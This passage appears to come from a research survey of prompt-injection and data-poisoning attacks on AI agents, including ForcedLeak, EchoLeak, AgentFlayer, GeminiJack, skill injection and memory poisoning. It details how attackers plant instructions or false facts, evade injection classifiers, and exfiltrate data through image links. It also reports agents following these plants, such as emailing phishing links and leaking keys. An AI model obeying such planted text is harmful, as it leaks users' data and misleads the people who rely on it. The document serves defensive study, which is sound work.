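The absence of reported leaks is only weak evidence that none occurred, because a leak is reported only if someone notices it and makes it public. Pedro and colleagues likewise suggest that limited disclosure may partly explain why public reports of destroyed databases are rare. Still, Pomerium overstates the demonstration by calling it an "incident" and a "data leak", because General Analysis ran the attack in a scenario it had built itself.

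### Phishing emails and cached answers

An attacker can also use a stored record to reach a company's employees. Trend Micro, a security software company, built a test agent called Pandora and connected it to Chinook, a public sample database. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes an attack in which someone plants text in a field of a customer's record, such as feedback or delivery instructions. When a customer service worker asks for that customer's purchase record, the agent runs the query correctly and passes the result to a model to summarise. The planted text makes the model write an email instead of a summary. The email imitates a notice from the company's IT department and links to a malicious site, and the agent sends it to other staff.

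This attack lets a stranger send messages from inside the company, where recipients are less likely to be suspicious, without stealing anything from the database. It requires an agent that can send email without anyone's approval. Trend Micro built the agent and chose its functions, so the study shows that the sequence is possible but not how many real products would allow it. The financial losses and regulatory penalties that Trend Micro warns of are inferences from the demonstration.

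Park also examined agents that search by meaning. These agents convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In Park's example, the attacker submits a record with a title and content, and the system caches the content with the title's embedding. When a user later asks about a similar title, the system retrieves the attacker's entry and gives it to the model that writes the summary.

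As with the value search in CodeS, the attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker anticipates what people will ask. The size of the table matters little if the attacker's entry is the closest match to the question. One entry can affect many users over time, and deleting the original record might not remove the cached copy.

### Sales forms in commercial products

Security firms have found similar weaknesses in products that companies already use. Salesforce sells software for managing customer records and a platform, Agentforce, for building agents that work with those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public website and stores each entry as a lead, a record of a possible customer. On 28 July 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw it named ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the flaw affected any organisation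 that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled, and had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

The attacker wrote the instructions in the form's description field. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* gives the field's limit as 42,000 characters, far more than a column name or a MySQL comment can hold. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. Companies collect leads to follow them up, so the attacker could reasonably expect such a request.

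SecurityWeek reports that the planted text in Noma's demonstration mixed harmless instructions with one to collect email addresses and send them to an outside server in a web request. Noma also found that Salesforce had let one of its trusted domains expire. An attacker could have registered that domain and used it to receive the data, which would have made the theft harder to detect.

Another firm, Capsule Security, used the same kind of form in a 2026 demonstration. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how instructions in a public lead form made an Agentforce agent email out customer records. Longform.social reports that a single entry was enough to extract many leads at once. Through a separate flaw in Microsoft Copilot, an entry in a SharePoint form could make the agent send customer data to an attacker's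 email address. Security Boulevard reports that both companies have patched the flaws, but Claw Times (2026), a small site relaying VentureBeat's coverage, reports Capsule's finding that Microsoft's January patch did not fully prevent data from leaving.

According to longform.social, Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection worked but called the data theft "configuration-specific" because customers could have chosen to require a person to approve the agent's actions. Claw Times reports that Salesforce has since made this approval the default for actions that send email. An employee who reads the request carefully can now stop the email, but the text from the form still enters the agent's context and can distort what the agent tells that employee about the lead.

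## Instructions in shared documents and other files

Files go through more steps than database records before they reach the model's context. A program first extracts the text, which can turn up words that people who open the file never see. In a large collection, a search then selects a few passages to show the model, so the agent can follow planted text only if it matches an employee's question.

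### What a program extracts from a file

A modern Word document, presentation or spreadsheet is a zipped folder of smaller files. One holds the main text, and others hold comments, speaker notes and properties such as the title and author. Office software displays only part of this material. A program that extracts text for a model usually copies the characters and ignores their colour and size, so the model receives white letters on a white page as ordinary text.

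| Place in the file | What a reader usually sees | What a program may extract |
|---|---|---|
| White or tiny text | Blank space | The text, in the middle of the visible sentences |
| Comments | Notes in the margin, unless the reader has hidden them | The full comments, or nothing if the program reads only the main text |
| Speaker notes | Nothing while someone is presenting | The notes, below the text of each slide |
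| File properties | Nothing without opening a separate window | Title, author and keywords |
| Spreadsheet cells far off screen, or in hidden rows and sheets | Nothing without scrolling or unhiding | The cells, mixed in with the visible ones |

Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on the program that converts the file. Microsoft's free converter MarkItDown includes speaker notes, and pandas, a Python library that many data agents use to open spreadsheets, reads hidden rows as ordinary data. Some agents instead turn each page into an image, which the model reads much as a person would. The model can't see white text on a white page in such an image, but it may still be able to read very faint text.

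An attacker needs to hide instructions only if people will open the file. When an agent searches a shared drive by itself, a plainly visible paragraph on page 40 of a supplier's catalogue may go unnoticed for as long as hidden text would.

### Getting a passage retrieved

A company's files rarely fit into a model's context, so most agents search them. A program splits each file into passages in advance. When an employee asks a question, the system compares embeddings, as in Park's example, and puts the few passages closest to the question into the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

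The chance that a planted passage works is the chance that the search retrieves it multiplied by the chance that the model follows it once it is in the context.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both parts in *PIDP-Attack*. They used three public collections of questions and passages, the smallest of which has more than two million passages. In the attacks that altered a collection, the attacker planted five passages, and the system retrieved five for each question. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The table gives the range across the three collections and eight models.

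| What the attacker did | Share of retrieved passages that the attacker wrote | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted the same five passages for all questions | 0–2% | 0–8% |
| Planted passages written for one known question | 88–100% | 77–100% |
| Added text to the user's question, planted nothing | None | 0–22% |
| Added text to the user's question and planted matching passages | 84–100% | 89–100% |

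The last row is the attack the researchers propose. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. They pick their own question and write passages that open with it and argue for a wrong answer. The text added to the user's question repeats the attacker's question and tells the model to answer that one instead. This added text makes the search more likely to retrieve the planted passages, which give the model apparent evidence for the wrong answer.

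But this attacker must be able to alter other people's questions, for instance through a compromised browser plug-in, and someone in that position may have simpler ways to do harm. The shop's supplier is more like the attacker in the second row. A supplier can't see the staff's questions but can guess many of them. The experiment gave the attacker the exact wording, so a supplier would probably succeed less often. The planted passages in that row also contained false claims rather than commands, so the success rates measure how often a model accepted a false claim, not how often it would follow a command.

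The retrieval figures apply to both kinds of text. Five planted passages were enough even among millions when they matched the question, but had almost no effect otherwise.

### EchoLeak: an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailbox, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, a security research team now part of Cato Networks, reported a way to steal data through it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which planted text in an email. Copilot searches emails along with documents, and anyone can email an employee, even without access to a shared folder.

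The attacker didn't know what the employee would ask, so Aim Labs wrote one long email with many sections. Each section began as a guide to a different topic, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and then repeated the same instructions. When a system splits this email into passages, each topic has a matching passage. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, although Ravia doesn't report how often.

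Microsoft had trained a classifier to block injected instructions. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Aim Labs asked for the most sensitive information in Copilot's context, which could include earlier chat messages and any files it had retrieved.

To get the data out, Aim Labs needed a link that Copilot would leave in its answer. Copilot removed links to outside websites but missed those with the address on a separate line, like a footnote. Aim Labs used this format for an image, so the employee's browser would request the address without a click. The browser accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The browser therefore sent the stolen data to Teams, which forwarded it to the attacker's server.

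The "zero-click" in Ravia's title means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The attack can only work once they ask Copilot a question that brings up the email, which most regular users would probably do sooner or later.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's database entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *EchoLeak* also describes a change to Copilot that strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming external content.

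Aim Labs demonstrated that EchoLeak could be used to steal data, but no actual theft is known. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection was "weaponized" to take data from a product in use. Willison, in a note on Ravia's post, also counts about a dozen earlier products with similar weaknesses. Ravia's narrower claim, that this was the first such attack on a major product to need no particular action from the victim, is easier to defend.

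A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reported that another flaw in the same product let outsiders obtain information. Microsoft classified it, like EchoLeak, as command injection. That class covers many techniques, so the new flaw doesn't necessarily mean that the EchoLeak fix had failed.

### A document uploaded to ChatGPT

In August 2025, the security firm Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's Connectors, which let the chatbot search services such as Google Drive. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a document with instructions in white letters one pixel high. The victim uploads the document and asks for a summary, so the instructions enter the context without a search having to find them. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported instead that sharing the document was enough.

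The hidden text first imitated the markers that close an uploaded document, so that what followed would seem to come from someone else. It then claimed that the user was a developer with a deadline who needed the API keys stored in their Drive. (An API key works like a password for a program.) It told ChatGPT to search the Drive for the keys, add them to the address of an image and not mention the change of task.

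The first version failed because OpenAI already knew that images could be used to leak data, and ChatGPT checked each image's address before displaying it. Zenity then moved its image to Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage service, whose addresses passed the check. The owner of an Azure store can log every request for an image, including any text added to the address, so the keys appeared in Zenity's log.

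Zenity concludes that OpenAI's protections are insufficient. Its demonstration supports this for a check that allows an entire storage service where anyone can rent space. Zenity also claims that the attack would work on any connected service. This is plausible because the method of sending the keys out doesn't depend on where they were stored, but Zenity demonstrated the theft only with Google Drive. Zenity doesn't mention a fix after the bypass.

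### A document shared with Gemini Enterprise

Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies, searches their emails, calendars and documents, much as Copilot does. Noma Security, which also published the ForcedLeak report on Salesforce, found that an outsider could plant instructions in any of these three sources, and named the attack GeminiJack.

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, a search on a related topic, such as the company's budgets, was enough to bring up the shared document without the victim opening it. The instructions in it were to look for confidential material across the sources the assistant could reach and put what it found in the address of an image. Displaying the answer sent the data to the attacker, as in the other two cases.

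Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma found the flaw in June 2025, told Google the same day and published it on 8 December. Google changed how its systems retrieve and index content, and separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related search product with the same flaw. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* adds that Google had resolved the problem by November but, according to Noma, had not disclosed the technical details. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the fix made the assistant less likely to follow planted instructions or only closed one route for sending data out.

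Nobody has reported a theft by this method either, although readers of incident databases could think otherwise. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) includes one assessment that Google fixed the flaw before it caused harm and another that the flaw directly caused harm by leaking sensitive information.

Blocking images wouldn't stop every attack through a shared file, because an attacker who shares a file can usually read it again later. The security software company Tenable (2026) reported such a case in a Google product. The attacker adds a malicious assistant to a canvas, a page on which several people can work, and shares the canvas with someone in another organisation. When the victim asks the assistant for data, that data is saved in the canvas, where the attacker reads it. The attacker therefore gets the data from the same file that carried the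 attack, as with the support ticket in the Supabase demonstration. Tenable told Google about the problem in December 2025, and Google planned to release a fix by 6 March 2026.

### Files that are meant to instruct

The shop's agent has no reason to follow instructions in a supplier's catalogue, but it is supposed to follow the shared file of business definitions. Agent skills are a more elaborate version of such a file. A skill is a folder containing instructions for a kind of task, such as making presentations, and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. The system prompt contains the name and a short description of each installed skill, and the agent opens the full instructions when they seem relevant to a task. Users can install skills from public marketplaces, and few read them closely first.

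Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that many defences look for instructions where there should be only data, which doesn't help with a file that consists of instructions, such as an agent skill. To measure the risk, they planted harmful lines in 23 skills and built 202 test cases, each pairing a planted instruction with a user's task. They ran the cases on coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using models from 2025 or earlier.

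In 76 cases, the planted instruction was one that no agent should follow, such as to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. In the other 126, whether the instruction was harmful depended on the circumstances. For example, one presentation skill told the agent to back up every document to a central server, which is sensible if the company owns the server but amounts to theft if an attacker owns it.

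When the agents had no other guidance, they carried out between 41 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) of the ambiguous instructions. Not all of these are clearly failures, since an agent that knows nothing about the server has little reason to refuse. Schmotz and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with a company policy in the system prompt that either forbade or approved the action. For three of the models, they also tested an attacker who could add a sentence to the skill's short description. The table shows the average rate at which those three models carried out the planted instruction.

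| Company policy | Instruction in the skill's main text only | Also a sentence in the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Forbids the action | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Approves the action | 43.1% | 50.1% |

An explicit ban helped, but the agents still broke it about a quarter of the time. Approval should have raised the rate, but the rate fell slightly, so the agents weren't simply applying the policy. The extra sentence made the attack more successful under all three conditions. A skill's description, like an MCP tool description, is already in the system prompt when the user's task arrives.

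The models differed much more on the plainly harmful instructions. Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5 per cent of them, Claude Opus 4.5 15.9 per cent, GPT-5.2 18.3 per cent and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3 per cent. An attacker can raise these rates by moving the planted line. GPT-5.2 carried out 38.9 per cent of a smaller set of instructions in at least one of five positions in the file. The wording of the user's task made no significant difference, which helps an attacker, who can't know what the user will ask.

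Hiding the harmful part in a script also worked better than writing it in the instructions. It raised the success rate from 53.7 to 62.8 per cent for the plainly harmful actions and from 53.8 to 71.8 per cent for the ambiguous ones, often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

Schmotz and colleagues argue that larger models alone won't solve the problem. Their results support this best for ambiguous instructions, where the agent needs to know who owns a server and general ability can't provide that information. For plainly harmful instructions, the low rates at which some models follow them suggest that better training can help considerably.

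### Notes that outlive the file

Deleting a planted file ends the attack only if the agent has kept nothing from it. Some agents store notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the steps that worked last time, and a planted file can add false notes to these, which researchers call memory poisoning. For example, a supplier's catalogue might say that the shop always counts a certain brand's sales before refunds. If the agent saves this as a company rule, the rule can distort sales reports long after someone deletes the catalogue.

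*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways that outside text gets into an agent's memory.

- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save anything useful, and the model decides that the text qualifies.
- The conversation grows too long, and the model condenses it into notes that include the text.
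- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure for next time, including one that the attacker added.

They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases. After each first session, they checked whether the attacker's message was in the agent's memory. If it was, they opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the answer or action reflected the message. In the table, "saved" is the share of attempts that got the message into memory, and "used later" is the share of those saved messages that affected the second session. OpenClaw doesn't save procedures, so the last attack doesn't apply to it.

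| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used later | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated until it seems important | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact that sounds useful | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
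| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Extra step in a saved procedure | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

An attack has to pass both stages to have any effect. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes saves notes more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it, so a saved note, like a passage in a planted file, must be retrieved before it can do harm. The features that make Hermes easier to attack are also meant to make it better at long tasks.

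The rates could be quite different with another model. For email, Slack and web pages, Dash and colleagues put the planted text directly into the prompt, labelled as outside data, so the agent did not have to find it. They left out agents whose memory several users share. If a company's employees shared such a data agent, one employee's question about a catalogue could affect the answers everyone else receives.

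Filters that look for injected commands miss many of these attacks, because a false claim about refunds, for example, contains no command. The best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested detected 84.44 per cent of the attacks with an obvious sign, such as an order to remember something, but only 42.50 per cent of the others. Cleaning up afterwards is also difficult, because current agents don't reliably record where their notes came from. A company that discovers a planted file can't simply look up which notes were based on it.

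## Commands, false facts and legitimate business rules

The usual definition of prompt injection concerns instructions, so it does not clearly cover a false claim, such as a supplier's note about refunds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the attack as instructions placed in outside content. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of injection attacks, the attacker tries to break the rule that a model should follow the system prompt and the user's message and treat everything else strictly as data.

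The shop's shared file of business definitions doesn't fit this rule, because it reaches the agent as data but the company wants the agent to follow it. Suppose the agent finds one of these texts while preparing a sales report. The last two come from examples in Wang and colleagues' *Data Agents Under Attack*.

| Text | Writer | Kind of text | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exclude refunded orders" | The data team | Authorised business rule | Follow it |
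| "Exclude refunded orders" | An outsider | The same rule, without authority | Ignore it |
| A statement that revenue must be multiplied by 1.5 | An outsider | False fact | Ignore it |
| An order to export the customer records | An outsider | Command | Refuse and alert someone |

The export order has nothing to do with a sales report, so a program could notice the mismatch without knowing who wrote the order. The false multiplier looks more normal, because many databases store amounts in thousands or in another currency, with a note on how to convert them. But an accountant could still show that it is false by comparing the agent's total with the shop's bank statements.

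Nobody can check "Exclude refunded orders" that way, because it is neither true nor false. A company may choose whether to count refunded orders, and the rule applies only if someone with the authority to decide has adopted it. If the data team has no such rule, a supplier whose trowels are often returned could do harm by getting the sentence into the shared file. An agent that leaves out refunded orders will report that no customer has returned the trowel for a refund.

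### Why a test of wording fails

Suppose a filter's only input is the sentence "Exclude refunded orders". The input is the same whether an outsider or the data team wrote it, so the filter blocks the attack and the legitimate rule with the same probability, *q*. The chance of letting the attack through is 1 − *q* and the chance of blocking the legitimate rule is *q*, so the two add up to 1 for any such filter.

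Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a similar argument about agents. They compare two situations in which an agent has exactly the same information. In one, an action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has forged the claim that makes it look appropriate. The agent will take the action with the same probability in both, so anything that makes it less likely to carry out the attack also makes it less likely to do the legitimate work.

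They acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that such pairs always exist, since an agent may be able to verify a claim. An agent can't tell the data team's sentence from the outsider's by wording alone, but it could do so with a reliable record of who last edited the shared file.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested existing filters on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ by a single clause. In one example, someone in a contracts department sends a draft agreement. In one version, the sender claims that company policy has already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, the sender says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, were used to pick out the emails that claimed authority. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better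 than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was somewhat unfair, because neither kind of email contains the phrases that such classifiers learn to recognise, and the classifiers had no information about what the user had authorised. The results still show that a filter for those phrases offers little protection against a false claim of authority.

An agent that ignored all instructions in outside data would avoid the problem but be much less useful. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks that they can complete only by following a helpful instruction they find along the way. An everyday example is a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Filters such as ProtectAI and PIGuard could not tell these instructions from attacks, and agents using the filters completed almost none of the tasks. Similarly, a data agent that ignored the shop's shared file would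 go back to guessing what "best-selling" means.

*AgentDyn* suggests that an instruction's position can help show whether to trust it, since an instruction in an official part of a web page is generally more reliable than the same words in a customer review. This works only where outsiders can't write to the trusted place. It helps little with a file that most of the staff can edit, or with column names from a supplier's spreadsheet.

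### Forged signs of authorship

An agent with no reliable record of who wrote a text may look for clues in the text itself, but an attacker can fake those clues. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model rewrite emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply that the user had not authorised. The original emails worked in 0.67 per cent of cases, and the rewritten ones in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as the user's instruction.

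The attacking model had the assistant's system prompt and up to 45 attempts per scenario, advantages an outsider would usually lack. But its first email succeeded 61.4 per cent of the time. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3 per cent on GPT-5.4 to 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro.

Attackers can also forge the structure around a text. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe an email tool that returns each message with separate fields for sender and body. The email service fills in the sender, so the agent can reasonably rely on that field, but anyone can write the body. The body of the attacker's email contains characters that imitate the end of that message and the start of another from a colleague. The program that handles the data still processes one email, but the model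 interprets it as two and attributes the second to the colleague.

The imitation needn't be exact. Even when the tool escapes the attacker's quotation marks, the model may still read them as the boundary of a field. Across six models, the technique succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of attempts on data in JSON, a common format for tool results. Choi and colleagues did not test it on query results, but a supplier's description could plausibly imitate another row or column. Adding a "written by" column to the result would therefore not be enough if the model reads that column as text like the rest.

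*NetInjectBench* (2026) similarly tests whether agents that manage computer networks use their tools when the only authorisation appears in text an outsider could have written.

### The design of *Data Agents Under Attack*

In a June 2026 study, Wang and colleagues assume two kinds of attacker. One is an outside contributor who supplies data, and the other is a malicious or compromised employee who types questions to the agent. The two can work together, but in most of the attacks an outsider plants the text and an innocent employee later triggers it with an ordinary question. Neither attacker can change the model, the agent's code, the company's actual policies or the database software.

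The researchers tested four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services (Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational analytics agent). They used business databases from fields such as finance and online retail, and tested the commercial services in May 2026.

The researchers defined fourteen attack techniques. For each, a language model wrote five templates that worked in different ways and fitted each template to five databases, using real table and column names. This produced 25 payloads per technique and 350 in total. The four open-source agents and Databricks received all 350. BigQuery's agent runs only SQL, so three techniques didn't apply and it received 275. The researchers then repeated all 350 on DB-GPT with each of three other models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

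The definition of success depended on what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's goal | Techniques | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack: make the agent do or disclose something it shouldn't | 6 | It has any unauthorised effect, even within a single reply |
| Mislead: make the agent give a wrong answer | 4 | The agent's figure is within 10 per cent of the attacker's target |
| Drain: make the agent waste resources | 4 | The request takes more than five times the tokens or time of a harmless one |

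A single altered reply counts as a hijack, just as an escape from the agent's isolated environment does. Of the 150 hijack attempts on each open-source agent, between 0 and 9.3 per cent reached the host computer, the network or files outside the permitted workspace. The drain techniques and three of the hijack techniques depend on what a user types, for example a series of harmless-looking queries that together reveal a protected record.

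### Agents that reject commands but believe documents

The other seven techniques place the attacker's text in a stored record, a comment or a file.

| Planted text | Databricks | BigQuery | Range for the open-source agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL code in a cell or column comment | 0% | 24% | 0–48% |
| Python code or system commands in a text field | 0% | Not applicable | 16–68% |
| False claim of wider access rights | 0% | 0% | 24–56% |
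| False fact in a comment, description or analyst's note | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |
| False content in an uploaded file that the agent converts and stores | 44% | Not applicable | 8–76% |
| Document that contradicts the structured data | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
| Forged policy file | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |

The Databricks agent blocked all planted code and all false claims of access rights. When it refused a hijack attempt, it often cited a security or product policy. But it adopted the attacker's figure in four out of five cases when a document contradicted the database or a forged policy file contradicted a genuine one. This is probably because its policies limit which actions it may take and what it may disclose, and a report with inflated revenue violates neither.

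Wang and colleagues say the rates for documents are high because agents have no rule for which source takes precedence. In their example, the comment on a revenue column is an instruction to use the amounts as stored, but the agent follows an instruction in a planted file to multiply them by 1.5. An attacker forges a policy file by making it look newer, more detailed or more official than the genuine one.

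An agent may sometimes be right to follow such a file. An employee who found two versions of a policy would probably also follow the newer and more detailed one, and would usually be right. The sensible response is to report the conflict or ask someone who knows. The study included no genuine newer files, so it can't show whether an agent that resisted the forgery had recognised it or would have ignored a real update too.

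The agents often didn't retrieve comments, descriptions and notes, so the lower rates for false facts in these fields don't show that agents distrust comments. In a system like AgentNLQ, which adds column descriptions to the system prompt, an attacker would not need the agent to retrieve them.

The researchers removed a similar obstacle from the BigQuery document tests. The service normally uses a separate step to extract text from a file, but they supplied the misleading evidence as plain text to study only whether the agent would trust it. The 84 and 88 per cent success rates therefore apply to text that has already reached the model. In practice, an attacker would also need the extraction step to pass on the planted passage. The difference between 8 per cent for false facts in fields and 84 per cent for documents partly reflects which text the model saw.

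The lowest rates for the open-source agents also need some care, because DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, so many attacks on it could not work. Excluding this agent, the rates range from 16 to 100 per cent for contradictory documents and from 36 to 68 per cent for forged policies. DeepAnalyze, which runs on its own small model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest rate for each of the four misleading techniques.

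### How precise the rates are

Each percentage in the table is based on 25 attempts. If the true attack success rate is *p*, the chance that 25 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)²⁵. It falls to 2.5 per cent when *p* is 13.7 per cent, so an agent that blocked all 25 attacks could still have a true attack success rate of almost 14 per cent. The same method gives these 95 per cent intervals for the other results.

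| Successful attacks | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 25 | 0% | 0–14% |
| 6 of 25 | 24% | 9–45% |
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 59–93% |

The difference on Databricks between planted code and misleading documents is far too large to be chance. The difference between 80 per cent on Databricks and 84 per cent on BigQuery is a single attempt and could easily be chance.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 25 attempts were not independent. They came from five templates, and a template that works on one database may well work on the other four. In the extreme case, each template succeeds on every database or on none, so each technique has only five independent results. Zero successes in five would be compatible with a true rate of up to 52 per cent.

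Wang and colleagues chose the templates to cover different ways of carrying out each technique, so they aren't a random sample of what attackers write either. All the payloads were fixed before the first run. A real attacker could revise a failed payload and try again, as the model did in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, and would probably succeed more often.

The 10 per cent margin for misleading answers can also cause an agent to be counted as misled when it ignored the planted rule. If the rule would change a total by only 8 per cent, an agent that ignored it would still give a figure close to the attacker's target. The researchers report no runs without the planted text that would show how often this happened. They did test stricter margins on the open-source agents, which helps because an agent that follows the rule correctly should land almost exactly on the target. With a margin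 of 1 per cent, DeepAnalyze's rate for contradictory documents stayed at 100 per cent and DB-GPT's fell only from 52 to 44 per cent. LAMBDA's fell from 16 to 4 per cent, so most of its few apparent failures may not have been caused by the document.

No such check exists for the two commercial services. Wang and colleagues calculated the underlying error measure only for the open-source agents, whose full records they could see, and don't explain how they judged success on the commercial ones.

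### Results with other models

When the researchers changed the model in DB-GPT, they kept the rest of the agent the same.

| Planted text | DeepSeek-V3.2 (original) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL code | 24% | 44% | 48% | 24% |
| Python code or system commands | 68% | 48% | 16% | 44% |
| False claim of wider access rights | 24% | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| False fact in a field | 16% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
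| False content in a converted file | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Document that contradicts the structured data | 52% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Forged policy file | 36% | 44% | 28% | 28% |

The three replacement models were misled much less often by documents that contradicted the database, and the difference is too large to be chance. They were not clearly better at resisting forged policy files. This is roughly what one would expect if the difficulty is in establishing which source has authority. A model can learn to discount a stray document that contradicts a column comment, but when two policy files disagree, it needs evidence of which one the company issued.

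Some attacks worked on all four models. Wang and colleagues mention one that caps high values and presents this as a legitimate statistical choice, which it often is. The identical 20 per cent rates for converted files could come from a single template that succeeded on all five databases.

Databricks and BigQuery accepted contradictory documents far more often than DB-GPT did with any of the four models. The way an agent presents a document to the model may therefore matter at least as much as the choice of model, although Wang and colleagues don't identify the models behind the commercial services. These rates may not apply to current systems, because all four developers have since released newer models, and Databricks and Google can change their services at any time.

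### How models choose between conflicting sources

A model with no rule of precedence still tends to prefer some sources to others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured these preferences in 13 open-weight models. They gave each model two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose one version. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the model's choice. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

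All the models preferred a table with a named source to one labelled as having no source. When both tables had a source, the models as a group ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. However, repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

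Schuster and colleagues also gave the models the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered, which was the right response when neither table had a source. The models gave this option a probability ranging from 0.2 per cent for two of the OLMo-2 models to 59.4 per cent for one version of Qwen2.5, and most still usually chose an answer from one of the tables.

These preferences are reasonable for public information, but the source labels were only text, and the models couldn't check them. A supplier could exploit the preferences by labeling a planted note as a notice from the finance department, or by repeating a false claim in the descriptions of twenty products. The experiment used older models, multiple-choice questions and no company documents, so it doesn't show how often either trick would work on the shop's agent.

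### False facts as a data-quality problem

Some researchers don't count planted false facts as prompt injection. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that plants passages with false claims for a search to retrieve. It distinguishes this attack from injection partly because planted instructions are easier to detect. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes its own planted misinformation as "related to, but distinct from, prompt injection". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists malicious data separately from indirect injection.

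There is a good case for this view. Companies had wrong data long before they had language models, and a false price can just as easily make a conventional report wrong or mislead a human reader. If every false statement that reached a model counted as an injection, the term would cover most errors in a database and would no longer identify a particular weakness.

Choi and colleagues take the opposite view and class forged data as a kind of indirect injection. OpenAI's usage is mixed. *Understanding prompt injections* again refers to instructions in its definition, but OpenAI also gives the example of an email whose misinformation tricks an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

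The argument for treating the false multiplier as an injection is that it works the same way as the export command. A supplier could write either one in the same description field, and both succeed because the agent doesn't check whether a supplier has any authority over the shop's accounts or customer records. An ordinary data-quality check wouldn't find the multiplier, because the planted sentence leaves every order in the table correct and changes only what the agent does with them.

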